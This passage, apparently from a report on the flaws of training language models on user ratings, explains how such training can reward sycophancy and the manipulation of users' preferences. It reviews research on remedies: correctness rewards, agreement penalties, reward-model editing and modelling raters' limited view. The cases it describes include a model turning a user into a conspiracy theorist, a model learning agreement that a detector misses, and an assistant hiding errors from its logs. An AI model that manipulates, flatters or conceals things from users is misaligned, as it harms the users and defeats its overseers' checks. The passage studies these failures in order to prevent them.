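The problem becomes harder if using a model changes what people want. A user whom a model has turned into a conspiracy theorist, like Bob in the earlier example, may sincerely rate that model highly. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to scoring a system by what people think at the end, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

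Their eight possible objectives each use a different version of the person's preferences, or limit how the system can change them:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It converts Bob if it plans far enough ahead |
| Their preferences at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Their preferences at the start | It can prevent them from changing their mind, or lead them somewhere they will hate |
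| The preferences they would probably have had without the system | It can still lead them somewhere they will hate, and gives up on helping them improve their preferences |
| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how those preferences develop | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| Their preferences now, with no planning ahead | It may still use tricks that work immediately, and is less capable |
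| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, so that none is worse off than if the system did nothing | It may have to do nothing |

Using the person's earlier preferences can go badly wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He wouldn't pursue poetry on his own, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, rating it −10 at every step. An assistant that follows his original preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however much he dislikes it.

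Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. A system that averages Bob's ratings over a fixed period will convert him, just as one that adds them up will. If it instead gives fixed weights to the sceptical Bob and the converted Bob, the designer has to choose the weights. With equal weights, the sceptic's −100 and the convert's +100 for each exposure cancel out, so even a slight change in the weights determines whether the system should expose him. The fourth objective in the table is an average that weights each set of preferences by how likely it would be without the system. This protects Bob if he would have stayed sceptical, but it still lets the assistant push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept that ambition without the assistant.

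Planning further ahead can help or hurt. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should discourage tricks that users later regret, such as clickbait, which gets attention now but makes people trust the recommendations less. But some kinds of influence increase total satisfaction only in the long term. Suppose changing a user's tastes loses 20 points of satisfaction now but gains one point every week afterwards. A system that looks ten weeks ahead would leave the user alone, while one that looks a year ahead would change their tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for a simple class of models in which the change is permanent. If the system can achieve higher average satisfaction after the change than without it, it always has an incentive to make the change once it plans far enough ahead.

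Some influence is also desirable, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. The last objective in the table is meant to allow for this by permitting any influence that every version of the person would accept. Carroll and colleagues admit that no such influence exists in many settings, including Bob's.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training on users' ratings, but the developer then loses free data about what users want, including useful complaints. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Paid raters are more expensive, and some of them also prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that it may help to have someone other than the user rate the answer, since a user who holds a false belief will probably prefer an answer that agrees with it.

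When answers can be right or wrong, developers can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect reward. Rewarding correctness requires reliable answers or thorough tests, which are expensive to produce and don't exist for much of the personal advice people ask for.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common, which is 0.41 in the example above. The model would still agree 20% of the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase. The penalty is easy to calculate, but the developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when the model only hints at it. A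 model trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Others have shown that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their smaller one preserves more of the benefits of training.

Editing the reward model directly has given mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove the part of several reward models' internal activity that separated agreement with a user from disagreement. On one set of maths questions, the edit reduced the rate at which one reward model abandoned a correct judgement in favour of the user's wrong answer from 60% to 42%. For another model, the rate rose from 76% to 89%.

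A model can also become too reluctant to agree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that sycophancy is closely connected to a model's ability to use information from the conversation, so reducing sycophancy risks weakening that ability. If Alice tells her booking assistant that the hotel flooded last week, it should believe her unless it has good reason not to, but an assistant that has learned to resist its users may be less likely to do so.

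A more ambitious remedy is to treat ratings as evidence from someone with a limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, telling the learning algorithm what the rater believed after seeing each log. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four, while the adapted version chose correctly in three, one of them by luck. The adapted version failed in a case like the first situation in the installation example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has arranged to hide errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the ratings how much the user minds this.

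In practice, developers would also have to work out what each rater believes. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred objective if the ratings contain enough information to identify it. They suggest paying some raters to inspect all of the work and combining their ratings with cheaper ones from people who see only part of it.
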